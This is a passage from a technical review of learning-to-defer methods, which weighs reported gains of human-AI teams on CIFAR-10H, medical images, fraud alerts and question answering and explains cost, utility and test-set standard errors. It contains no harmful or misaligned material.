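| Deferral loss in two steps | 96.03 ± 0.21 | 60.8% | 98.1% | 92.8%* |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09 ± 0.40 | 79.5% | 96.1% | 91.2%* |
| Always asking the expert | 95.22 | 0% | – | 95.2% |

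An asterisk marks a value calculated from the published averages, so it is approximate.

The best system's published gain is 1.2 points over the confidence baseline. That baseline scored 0.13 points lower than asking the expert about every image, a difference smaller than the standard deviation from sampling the expert's answers. The best system therefore gains about 1.1 points over always asking the expert.

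The calculated values suggest that this gain came from the images the best system kept. It kept 52% of the images, and on those its classifier was right 99.2% of the time, compared with about 97.1% for the expert. An advantage of 2.1 points on about half of the images gives the 1.1 points overall. The confidence comparison kept 79% of the images, but on those its classifier was only about as accurate as the expert (96.1% against 96.3%), so it gained nothing. Its classifier was probably overconfident. A confidence threshold, tuned on held-out images, might have corrected this, but the experiment did not include one.

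Mozannar and Sontag also highlight that their classifier was 3.1 points more accurate than the confidence baseline's on the images each had to answer. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because their system deferred on 48% of the images and the baseline on only 21%, which left their classifier with an easier set.

Whether 1.1 points is a good result depends on how much an expert's time is worth. The best system was more accurate than always asking the expert and needed about half as many consultations, but it needed more than twice as many as the confidence comparison. It would tie with the confidence comparison if each consultation counted as 0.043 errors, or about one error per 23 consultations.

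The results also do not include the classifier's accuracy when it answers every image. A carefully trained network of this type can reach 96.2% alone, so a team at 96.29% would be barely more accurate, even though it consults a person on nearly half of the images.

### Nine tasks with human labels

Three years later, Mozannar and colleagues ran a much broader test. Besides simulated experts, it covered nine tasks with recorded human answers from five datasets:

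- COMPAS, where people predicted whether defendants would reoffend
- CIFAR-10H
- the tweets from the 2020 hate-speech experiment, now with real annotators' answers
- ImageNet-16H, which has 1,200 photographs in 16 categories at four levels of added noise
- chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for two different findings

They randomly split each dataset five times into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. For the tweets and X-rays, the expert was a random annotator from the group whose consensus served as the correct label. The other datasets had human answers that were separate from the correct labels.

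Their main result was that the new loss performed as well as or better than the older methods on real data. The table below gives differences in system accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies. A positive number means the system trained with the loss named first was more accurate. The "2020 loss" is the cross-entropy deferral loss. The numbers of test cases are approximate.

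| Task | Test cases per split | New loss minus confidence threshold | New loss minus confidence comparison | 2020 loss minus confidence comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 200 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 240 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 240 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
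| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 240 | −0.7 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 240 | −0.1 | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung | 800 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| X-ray, airspace opacity | 800 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| **Average** | | **−0.06** | **+0.29** | **−0.78** |
| **Wins and losses** | | **4 and 5** | **6 and 3** | **2 and 6, one tie** |

On average, the new loss matched a confidence threshold, which uses the human answers only to choose one cut-off, and was about 0.3 points better than the confidence comparison. This is weak evidence of an advantage, since nine tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. The published accuracies also have no error bars.

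Four of the nine tasks use the same photographs, so the nine results are not independent. If each dataset counts once, the new loss's average gain over the confidence comparison falls from 0.29 to 0.12 points. Most of the 0.29-point gain comes from the two noisiest versions of ImageNet-16H.

Part of the gain may also come from how the methods set their cut-offs. Mozannar and colleagues used validation data to tune a cut-off for both the new loss and the confidence threshold to maximize system accuracy. They did not tune one for the confidence comparison, so an overconfident classifier would hurt it more. This could also explain why the confidence threshold beat the confidence comparison on six of the nine tasks, by 0.34 points on average, even though the threshold does not model where people do well.

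The 2020 loss scored 0.8 points lower on average than the confidence comparison. The average deficit falls to 0.4 points without the noisiest ImageNet-16H task, which had only about 840 training images. On CIFAR-10H, the 2020 loss trailed the confidence comparison, although it had been ahead three years earlier. The confidence comparison scored 96.8% in the new experiment, up from 95.1% in the old one, an increase larger than the 2020 loss's original lead.

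A few of the results are little help in comparing the methods. For collapsed lungs, four of the seven methods scored exactly 97.8%. Methods this different probably tied because they made nearly the same decisions, perhaps by sending every X-ray to the radiologist. Mozannar and colleagues also tested two further X-ray findings, fractures and nodules or masses, but left them out of the summary table. No method beat the radiologist on either, and the new loss learned to defer. Another older method, differentiable triage, was part of the four-way tie on collapsed lungs but came last or next to last on the other eight human-labelled tasks. Mozannar and colleagues note that it was designed for data with probabilities for the human's answers. Here it had only one recorded answer per case.

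They advise starting with the confidence comparison because it is simple and often performs well. They also recommend the 2020 loss and the one-vs-all loss for flexible models such as deep networks, the exact search for small datasets where a linear model is suitable, and the new loss broadly when accuracy is the goal. Starting with a simple baseline is sensible given these results. However, they also write that the confidence comparison outperforms the confidence threshold, while on the human-labelled tasks the threshold did better more often. For a new project, it makes sense to try both, since a confidence threshold takes very little extra work.

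Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-10H again in 2026, with several seeds and repeated draws of the human answers, which makes it easier to distinguish a method's effect from chance.

### Choosing a person as well as deciding whether to ask

Choosing a good worker for each image may improve results more than relying on an average annotator. Bary and colleagues tested this without training a deferral model. For each image, they used conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels, calibrated to contain the correct label with a chosen probability. If the set had one label, the classifier answered. Otherwise, they sent the image to the person with the best record of telling those labels apart.

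The method beat both the classifier alone and the best available person, chosen for each image with hindsight, by up to 0.62 ± 0.12 points on CIFAR-10H and up to 1.05 ± 0.95 points on ImageNet-16H. These are the largest gains among several combinations of networks and scoring rules, and each uses the setting that maximised accuracy.

Their highest accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 99.57%. Since the gain was never more than 0.62 points, the best available person must have been right about 99% of the time in that test, compared with 94.9% for the average worker. Choosing the best person over an average worker therefore added about 4 points, even without the classifier. This also explains why their team scored so much higher than the 96.29% of Mozannar and Sontag, whose expert was a randomly chosen worker.

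Bary and colleagues tested the method under favourable conditions. They estimated each person's strengths from all of that person's other answers in the dataset, whereas a new workplace would have no such record at first. On ImageNet-16H, the people had labelled noisy photographs while the classifier received clean ones. The researchers also did not compare the method with a trained deferral system, so their results show that a method can work well without deferral training but cannot establish that such training is unnecessary.

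*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also involves choosing between people, but its three experts are groups of CIFAR-10H answers with added noise. It also corrupts the images to make consulting an expert worthwhile. Over five runs, the new method was more accurate and had a lower average cost than a baseline that deferred whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5 and then picked an expert at random. The paper does not test a much harder baseline, one that uses a tuned threshold and always asks the best group, so the gain may come mostly from not choosing experts at random.

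CIFAR-10H may be too easy for current classifiers. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) used it as a negative control, a case where human answers should rarely change the best decision. The study paired seven pretrained classifiers with 50 annotators on ten yes-or-no tasks, one for each class. Among the 10% of cases where the person and the classifier disagreed most, taking the person's answer into account would not change the best action in 94.5% to 96.9%. A person's answer can make a probability estimate more accurate without moving it across the point where the decision changes.

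On chest X-rays, the correlation between how much a reader's answer improved the probability estimate and how much it improved the decision was 0.48, compared with 0.02 on CIFAR-10H. This study combined human answers with the classifier's output instead of deferring to one or the other, but the same caution applies to deferral. A tiny gain on CIFAR-10H is partly due to the dataset, and it shouldn't be used to predict what a radiologist could add.

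### A glaucoma study with no doctor in it

A gain from real experts seems more likely with medical images. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, reserving a tenth for testing. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually damages nerve fibres.

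This study neither recorded nor simulated any doctor's answers, and its training losses reward deferral equally whether or not a real doctor would have been right. This is in effect rejection learning, so the learned methods had no information about an expert's strengths that could have given them an advantage.

Wundram and Baumgartner scored each method by its balanced accuracy on the images it did not defer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma, which stops the healthy eyes, 97% of the total, from dominating the score. If a method defers the right images, its score should rise as the method defers more.

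Performance rose for three of the uncertainty methods, including the simplest, which uses only the classifier's output probability. Another uncertainty method, Monte Carlo dropout, got steadily worse as it deferred more images. The two learned methods improved at first and then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of these two had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right.

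Before deferral, the learned methods had balanced accuracies of 0.746 and 0.711, within the range of the uncertainty methods. The highest published value was 0.766, for both Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which samples from a range of plausible network weights. SWAG's accuracies on the two groups average 0.777, not 0.766, so one of its published numbers must be wrong.

The researchers also added blur and noise to the test images. SWAG performed best on these images, while the learned methods became harder to control because small changes in the deferral cost caused large changes in the share of images deferred. None of the models classified photographs from a different camera well enough for a comparison of deferral to be very informative.

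The researchers trained ten versions of each learned method with different deferral costs, while they could try 200 thresholds on a single uncertainty model. They also chose the final uncertainty models by classification performance but the learned models by validation loss. The study gives good reason to include a simple uncertainty threshold as a baseline, but it cannot show how a doctor and classifier would perform together, because the score ignores every deferred image.

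### People and a language model on 1,586 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more varied test with real people. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering general and specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them, with three to five people per question. The AI, a small language model from 2025 called GPT-5-mini, answered each question 20 times so that its most common answer could be used.

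They dropped one source with 300 questions because the AI was already right on 98.3% of its test questions. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, they used 40% to set the routing rules and the other 952 to measure the results. The AI alone was right on 68.9%, the majority vote of the people on 49.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI was a net four questions. Xu and colleagues calculated that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting such an effect, so it is unclear from this result whether there was a small gain or none.

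Xu and colleagues tested routing between people and an existing AI that they had not trained to complement people, so the small gain is not evidence against joint training. Their rules compared the AI's confidence with a threshold, with the person's confidence, or with both. The two rules that reached 69.3% needed the person's confidence, which is known only after the person has answered. This gives them an advantage over ordinary deferral, where the system must decide whether to defer before asking the person.

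Perfect routing would have added 8.9 points, because the people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. They left between 93% and 99% of the questions to the AI, because its confidence poorly predicted when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted correctness no better than chance.

Low AI confidence also did not mean that people would do better. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working without help. Perfect routing would have reached 53.3% on these questions, so people got some right that the AI got wrong, but the confidence scores could not reliably identify which ones.

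The choice of people may explain part of the result, since all of them were members of the public and some of the questions require graduate-level science. They outscored the AI on only one source, a deception task, by 83.3% to 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60. Specialists might have added much more on the science questions, but a stronger AI than GPT-5-mini would leave fewer mistakes to correct.

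## Gains measured as cost or utility

A method can raise system accuracy simply by consulting the expert more often, as joint training did in some of the CIFAR experiments. Measures of cost and utility account for this by penalizing each consultation. The size of the gain depends on the penalties researchers choose, and they often report it in units harder to interpret than points of accuracy.

### Total loss and team utility

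Total loss is the team's error rate plus a penalty for consultations. Suppose a team misdiagnoses 120 of 1,000 X-rays and consults the radiologist about 300 of them, with each consultation counted as 0.1 errors. Its total loss is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. A new method that cuts this loss by 2% lowers it to 0.147. The absolute gain is 0.003, or 0.3 points, equivalent to three fewer misdiagnoses or 30 fewer consultations per 1,000 X-rays. A reader who took "2%" to mean 2 points would overestimate the gain almost sevenfold.

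Averages of relative gains can also mislead. A 0.01 reduction in loss is a 20% cut when the loss was 0.05 and a 5% cut when it was 0.20. The average of the two percentages is 12.5%, but the combined loss fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, or 8%. Averaging percentages over a range of fees therefore gives extra weight to the fees at which the loss was already small.

Team utility starts from a reward instead of an error. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give the team 1 for a correct decision, subtract a penalty β for a mistake, and charge λ whenever the human does the work:

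| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts the AI's answer | 1 | −β |
| Human solves the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Averaged over all cases, this gives:

utility = 1 − (1 + β) × error rate − λ × share of cases the human solves

Utility is therefore total loss with the sign reversed and on a different scale, with a penalty of λ/(1 + β) errors for each case the human solves. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, each of those cases lowers utility as much as a quarter of an error. Avoiding one mistake per 100 cases, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy, raises utility by 0.02.

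### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues used total loss to compare joint training with fixed training, in which the classifier learns to work alone before the researchers add a rule for consulting the human. They used two datasets with recorded human answers:

- In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. One volunteer's answer served as the expert's, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct label. There were 10,000 training images and 4,000 test images.
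- In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. A panel working under realistic time pressure supplied the expert's answers for 127 slides, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct labels. Another 270 slides without panel answers helped to pretrain the models.

Most of their detailed results come from models that estimate the value of information. Such a model predicts how likely the team is to be right with and without the human's answer, and queries the human when the improvement is worth more than the fee. If the human's answer is predicted to raise the chance of being right from 80% to 92%, the gain is 0.12, so the model queries the human at a fee of 0.10 but not at 0.15. After a query, it combines the human's answer with its own evidence, whereas in ordinary deferral the human's answer is final.

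The model has three parts, which predict the correct label, the human's answer, and the correct label given the human's answer. Fixed training fits each part separately. Joint training fits all three together to a smooth version of the total loss. The table shows how much lower the total loss was with joint training, as a percentage of the loss with fixed training, for fees from 0 to 0.2:

| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Smallest cut (%) | Average cut (%) | Largest cut (%) |
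|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | – | 21.8 | 38.9 | 73.3 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 2.13 | 9.02 | 14.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | −1.05 | 8.89 | 13.5 |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | – | −3.10 | 4.51 | 10.4 |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 1 | – | −1.26 | 5.13 | 15.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 2 | 20 | −0.80 | 1.91 | 4.85 |
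| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 2 | 50 | −0.67 | 1.70 | 2.28 |

Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models "uniformly outperform or tie" the fixed ones. The average cut is positive in all nine settings, but the smallest cut is negative in five of them, meaning that joint training did worse for at least one fee. Some of these deficits are small enough that they might reasonably count as ties. Still, joint training had an advantage in the paper's plots, because at each fee they show the best of several joint models trained with different weights on errors and queries.

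The text also reports a 10–15% cut for two-layer models on Galaxy Zoo, but the table lists averages of about 9% and smallest cuts of 2.13% and −1.05%. In the row with an average of 0.03%, the cut is never negative and reaches 2.31%. That average and range are compatible only if the cut was almost exactly zero at about 99% of the fees, so one of the three numbers may be a misprint.

The table does not give the losses, so the percentages cannot be converted exactly into points. If the fixed model's loss were 0.15, as in the X-ray example, the average gain would be 5.8 points for the one-layer Galaxy Zoo model, about 1.4 for the two-layer Galaxy Zoo models, and 0.3 or less for the two-layer CAMELYON16 models. The Galaxy Zoo gains are convincing, and Wilder and colleagues found all the differences they plotted for that task statistically significant. On CAMELYON16, with only 127 slides, they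 could not establish significance for every value-of-information model.

### Model capacity and unequal error costs

A model without hidden units can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so it has to make some mistakes on a complicated task. Joint training can shift those mistakes to cases the human handles. This should help a larger model less, as the bound of Charusaie and colleagues also suggests.

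The value-of-information results on Galaxy Zoo fit the capacity explanation well, with an average cut of 38.9% for one layer and about 9% for two. Doubling the hidden units from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. Wilder and colleagues also tested simpler models that go directly from the image features to an answer and a decision to ask. On CAMELYON16, joint training of the two-layer versions cut the loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units and tied with fixed training at 50. On Galaxy Zoo, however, the published cuts for these simpler models are 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two. This is the opposite of what the capacity explanation predicts, so capacity matters but isn't the only thing that determines the gain.

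Wilder and colleagues also found that joint training helped more when they counted a missed cancer as two errors. In fixed training, each part of the value-of-information model learns its own probabilities, and the weights given to different errors affect only the model's final choice of action. Joint training uses these weights from the start, so the model can give up accuracy where errors count less.

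The evidence for this effect is weaker than that for capacity. Counting missed cancers double raised the average cut by 0.6 percentage points for the one-layer model, 0.1 for the model with 20 hidden units and 1.7 for the one with 50. The 1.7-point increase is measured from the suspicious average of 0.03%. The results for the simpler models are somewhat stronger evidence, since the two-layer versions went from a tie to a cut of up to 10%.

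On CAMELYON16, over 68% of the human errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the slides. The fixed model had an error rate of 29% on this group. The joint model made no errors there, although it made more errors than the fixed model on another group that the humans read almost perfectly. Joint training should produce this division of labour. But the first group contains only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides, and the total loss fell by only 2%.

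### When expected utility rises and realised utility falls

Bansal and colleagues simulated a person who sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case without help. In learning to defer, the system makes that choice, but the mathematics is almost the same because the simulated person follows a fixed rule.

Let p be the AI's confidence and a the person's accuracy. Accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. The person therefore accepts when

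p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The person accepts an answer if its confidence meets a threshold that takes the fee into account. In the main experiments the person was always right (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the threshold was 75%. If the person solves every case, the utility is exactly 0.5.

The person solves all the low-confidence cases, so the AI's mistakes on them do no harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected utility instead of their own accuracy. They started from the most accurate classifier because a randomly initialised one had low confidence on nearly every case, which left no gradient to train on.

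They tested a linear model and a small neural network on four real datasets, averaging over 50 random splits. Fico and German contain credit decisions, the recidivism data concern reoffending, and MIMIC concerns deaths in hospital. In each cell below, the value on the left is for ordinary training and the value on the right is for training on expected utility, calculated from the published changes:

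| Dataset and model | Expected utility | Realised utility | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fico, linear | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 | 72.9% → 48.2% |
| Fico, network | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 | 72.5% → 48.1% |
| German, linear | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 | 75.4% → 73.9% |
| German, network | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 | 75.2% → 71.6% |
| Recidivism, linear | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 | 66.9% → 49.9% |
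| Recidivism, network | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 | 67.4% → 50.6% |
| MIMIC, linear | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 | 88.1% → 87.7% |
| MIMIC, network | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 | 88.1% → 88.0% |

Expected utility rose in six of the eight cases, with an average change of +0.022 across all eight. Realised utility, which applies the rewards and penalties to the team's actual decisions, fell in all eight, with an average change of −0.041. Under these rewards and penalties, a loss of 0.041 is equivalent to about two extra mistakes per 100 decisions.

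Realised utility and expected utility differ only on cases where the person accepts the AI's answer. Realised utility scores these cases 1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Expected utility scores them 2p − 1, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so it changes with the classifier's confidence even if every decision stays the same.

Suppose a classifier is 80% sure about each of ten cases and gets eight right, so its confidence is accurate. The person accepts all ten answers, and realised utility is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. In the expected-utility formula, each correct answer counts 0.6 and each wrong one −0.6, for an average of 0.36. There are two ways to raise this number:

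- The classifier can become unsure, so that the person solves all ten cases. Expected utility rises from 0.36 to 0.50, but realised utility falls from 0.60 to 0.50.
- The classifier can claim to be 100% sure. Expected utility rises from 0.36 to 0.60, and realised utility stays at 0.60 because no decision changes.

Bansal and colleagues argue that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence, meaning that a classifier is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% sure. In this example, however, the formula rewards overconfidence. It also undervalues good advice, because when a calibrated classifier is between 75% and about 85% confident, accepting its answer is the better decision, but the formula gives a higher score to having the person solve the case.

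This probably explains the results on Fico and recidivism, where the retrained classifiers had low confidence in every case. Both utilities ended at exactly 0.500, the value of a person working alone, so four of the six increases in expected utility came from classifiers that no longer added anything to the person's own decisions. By realised utility, the original classifiers were helping. The linear models scored 0.575 and 0.520, compared with 0.500 without any AI. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless take the low starting values for expected utility as a warning that AI advice can be worse than none.

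On MIMIC, the retrained classifier made more high-confidence predictions, so the person solved fewer cases. Handing a case to the classifier lowers realised utility if the classifier has less than a 75% chance of being right. Realised utility fell, which suggests that the classifier was overconfident about many of the cases it took over.

Bansal and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the training loss and the metric of interest, a known difficulty in machine learning. They also considered a simpler explanation, that gradient descent had got stuck before finding a good classifier. To test it, they reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers. Expected utility rose on all four real datasets, by 0.022 to 0.121, while realised utility fell on all four, by 0.004 to 0.017, so the mismatch was not just a failure of optimisation.

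They then searched for the classifier with the highest realised utility. On test data, its utility was higher than with ordinary training by 0.005 on MIMIC and 0.007 on recidivism, but lower by 0.004 on Fico and 0.016 on German. They attribute the losses to overfitting. Ordinary training was already close to the best these small linear models could do. The clearest success came on an artificial dataset resembling their illustrative example, where training the linear model on expected utility raised realised utility from 0.593 to 0.654 even though the classifier became much less accurate. A less accurate classifier can therefore make a better teammate, but the real datasets offer little evidence that this happens often.

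Bansal and colleagues also varied the person's accuracy and the penalty for mistakes, using linear models. On Fico, the gain in expected utility was 0.013 with a perfect person and 0.133 with one who was right 80% of the time. On MIMIC, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero as the penalty rose from 1 to 5. This is compatible with the finding of Wilder and colleagues about unequal penalties. They raised the penalty for one type of mistake, so training can improve the result by trading one type for another. Raising the penalty for every mistake mainly makes a highly accurate person more attractive, leaving the AI fewer cases. The results for different penalties are given only as expected utility, so it is unclear whether actual decisions improved.

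No real people took part in these experiments. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that share decisions between people and models, calls the acceptance rule "over-simplified". Bansal and colleagues themselves describe tests with people as an important next step.

### Fraud alerts and limited analyst time

Researchers can represent the cost of an expert's time by charging a fee or by giving each expert a fixed number of cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, using one million artificial applications to open a bank account. The applications were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and a second classifier or one of nine simulated analysts then reviewed each alert.

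DeCCaF uses one model for the whole team to predict how likely each analyst is to be right about each alert. It then looks for the assignments that minimise total expected cost without exceeding any analyst's capacity. The main baseline was a one-vs-all system, which has a separate model for each analyst. It assigns each alert to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next highest if that analyst has no capacity left. Both systems use the same classifier, so the experiment compares ways of assigning alerts and does not test joint training of the classifier.

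Alves and colleagues used six scenarios, combining two alert volumes with three levels for the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed fraud. They simulated a different team of nine analysts for each scenario. They tested each team 25 times, pairing each of five random histories of who had reviewed which alert with each of five sets of capacities. In one set, the classifier and each analyst handled a tenth of the alerts, and in the others their shares varied.

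The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1. The savings are calculated from these rounded costs:

| Alert volume | Price of a false alarm | Classifier only | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Saving over one-vs-all | Tests in which DeCCaF beat one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 (6%) | 13 of 25 |
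| Lower | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 0.23 (6%) | 19 of 25 |
| Lower | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 0.93 (8%) | 24 of 25 |
| Higher | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.13 (15%) | 21 of 25 |
| Higher | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 0.36 (10%) | 25 of 25 |
| Higher | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 0.38 (7%) | 24 of 25 |

The published average saving is 8.4%. This was probably calculated against the one-vs-all system, since the rounded costs give a saving of 8.8% over that system. The largest relative saving, 15%, is equivalent to avoiding only about one missed fraud per 770 alerts. The 8% saving in the third row is equivalent to avoiding almost one per 100, about seven times as many.

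Alves and colleagues found that DeCCaF was significantly better than the one-vs-all system in five of the six scenarios. Their test treats the 25 results in each scenario as independent, but all 25 come from the same team of simulated analysts. These results show that the saving holds when the analysts' histories and capacities change. Only comparisons between scenarios provide evidence about different teams, and the scenarios also differ in their prices and alerts.

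The one-vs-all baseline was also weak in three scenarios, where it did no better than assigning alerts at random. DeCCaF reduces cost by an average of 7.8% compared with whichever of the two had the lower cost in each scenario, but by only about 1% in the first row.

Alves and colleagues conclude that modeling the analysts together helps. It may, but DeCCaF also plans all the assignments at once, while the baseline handles them one by one, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. In the two scenarios where false alarms were penalized least, the models of both systems ranked an analyst's likely successes and mistakes worse than chance would. DeCCaF still had its largest relative saving in one of these scenarios. Alves and colleagues point out that a system can gain even then by choosing the right alerts for the classifier.

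The costs in this study include wrong decisions but not analysts' time. Every assignment method must use the same amount of that time, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the 18–31% saving over the classifier alone excludes the cost of employing the nine analysts.

### Gains as the expert becomes more expensive

In 2026, Montreuil and colleagues added consultation penalties to their Fashion-MNIST experiment with eight simulated specialists. Consulting expert number j carried a penalty of β/j errors, so at β = 0.8 the penalties ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 errors per consultation. The table shows total loss averaged over four seeds, with gains in points calculated from the published losses. A classifier trained alone, which never defers, had a loss of 0.0844 regardless of the penalty. The one-vs-all loss was the best of the older methods throughout.

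| β | New loss | One-vs-all | Gain over never deferring | Gain over one-vs-all | Coverage with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0407 | 0.0465 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.0598 | 0.0689 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 0.0710 | 0.0800 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.0774 | 0.0915 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 91% |
| 0.8 | 0.0818 | 0.0992 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 94% |

As expert prices rose, the new loss's advantage over never deferring shrank, while its advantage over the one-vs-all system grew. At the two highest prices, every older deferral method cost more than never deferring. At β = 0.8, the new loss cost 17.5% less than the best older method but only 3.1% less than using no experts. Comparing only deferral methods would therefore make deferral look most worthwhile at the price where it saved very little.

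Montreuil and colleagues conclude from the last row that the system was still finding useful cases to defer. The remaining gain of 0.3 points could also come from a better classifier. Across the five values of β, the new system's classifier had an error rate between 8.0% and 8.5%, so at β = 0.8 the classifier might have matched the team's loss of 0.0818 without deferring any cases.

A good system should stop consulting experts once the fee is too high. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tested this on the Jena time series by raising the fee from 0 to 6.4 while keeping the experts the same. The share of predictions deferred to an expert fell from 100% with no fee to 39.9% at a fee of 1.6, 13.7% at 3.2 and zero at 6.4. At the highest fee, the system's cost was 4.183, the same as never deferring, while always deferring cost 8.898. Subtracting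 the fee from the cost of always deferring leaves about 2.5, so free experts would have saved about 1.7 per prediction. At a fee of 3.2, deferring some predictions was therefore worthwhile only if the system could pick out cases where experts helped much more than average.

These experiments treat the model's own answers as free, which may not hold in practice. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* of AI-assisted mammography modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. It covers AI support for radiologists, not learning to defer. It estimated that the AI would reduce human readings by 11,810, saving €20,703, but that its licence would cost €20,840. The model still projected an overall saving of €59,320 because cancer-related costs were lower.

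## How test-set size limits the gain that can be detected

Researchers estimate gains in accuracy or cost from a limited number of test cases, and a different set of cases would give a different estimate. With a few hundred cases, this variation is often larger than the gains that learning-to-defer papers report.

### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose each test case scores 1 if the system is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the system's true accuracy is a, the average score is also a. A right answer lies 1 − a above this average and has probability a, while a wrong answer lies a below it and has probability 1 − a. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a², which simplifies to a(1 − a). Averaging over n independent cases divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

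standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) justifies this formula by treating the test cases as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. This is usually the right view for deferral too, since a hospital cares more about its future patients than about the X-rays in a test set. In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy.

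Mozannar and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset for testing in their 2023 benchmark. The table shows the formula's result for five of their tasks, calculated from rounded accuracies, next to the new loss's gain over the confidence-comparison method.

| Task | Test cases | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 200 | 67% | 3.3 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 240 | 90% | 1.9 | +0.4 |
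| X-ray, airspace opacity | 800 | 91% | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,000 | 96.5% | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Hate speech | 5,000 | 92% | 0.4 | +0.3 |

Every difference in the last column is smaller than the standard error of a single accuracy on that task. The standard error grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, and it is 2.8 points on the noisiest version of ImageNet-16H, where the systems are right about 75% of the time.

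The formula assumes that the cases are independent. X-rays of the same patient are not, because they tend to be easy or hard together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A test set of 800 X-rays from 300 patients may therefore be much less informative than one of 800 X-rays from 800 patients.

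### Comparing two systems on the same cases

If two systems were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two systems with 90% accuracy and 240 images each, that is 2.7 points. But researchers normally test both systems on the same images. A test set with unusually many hard images then lowers both accuracies and has less effect on the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams, where a 10-point lead means more if both candidates sat the same exam than if one sat last year's.

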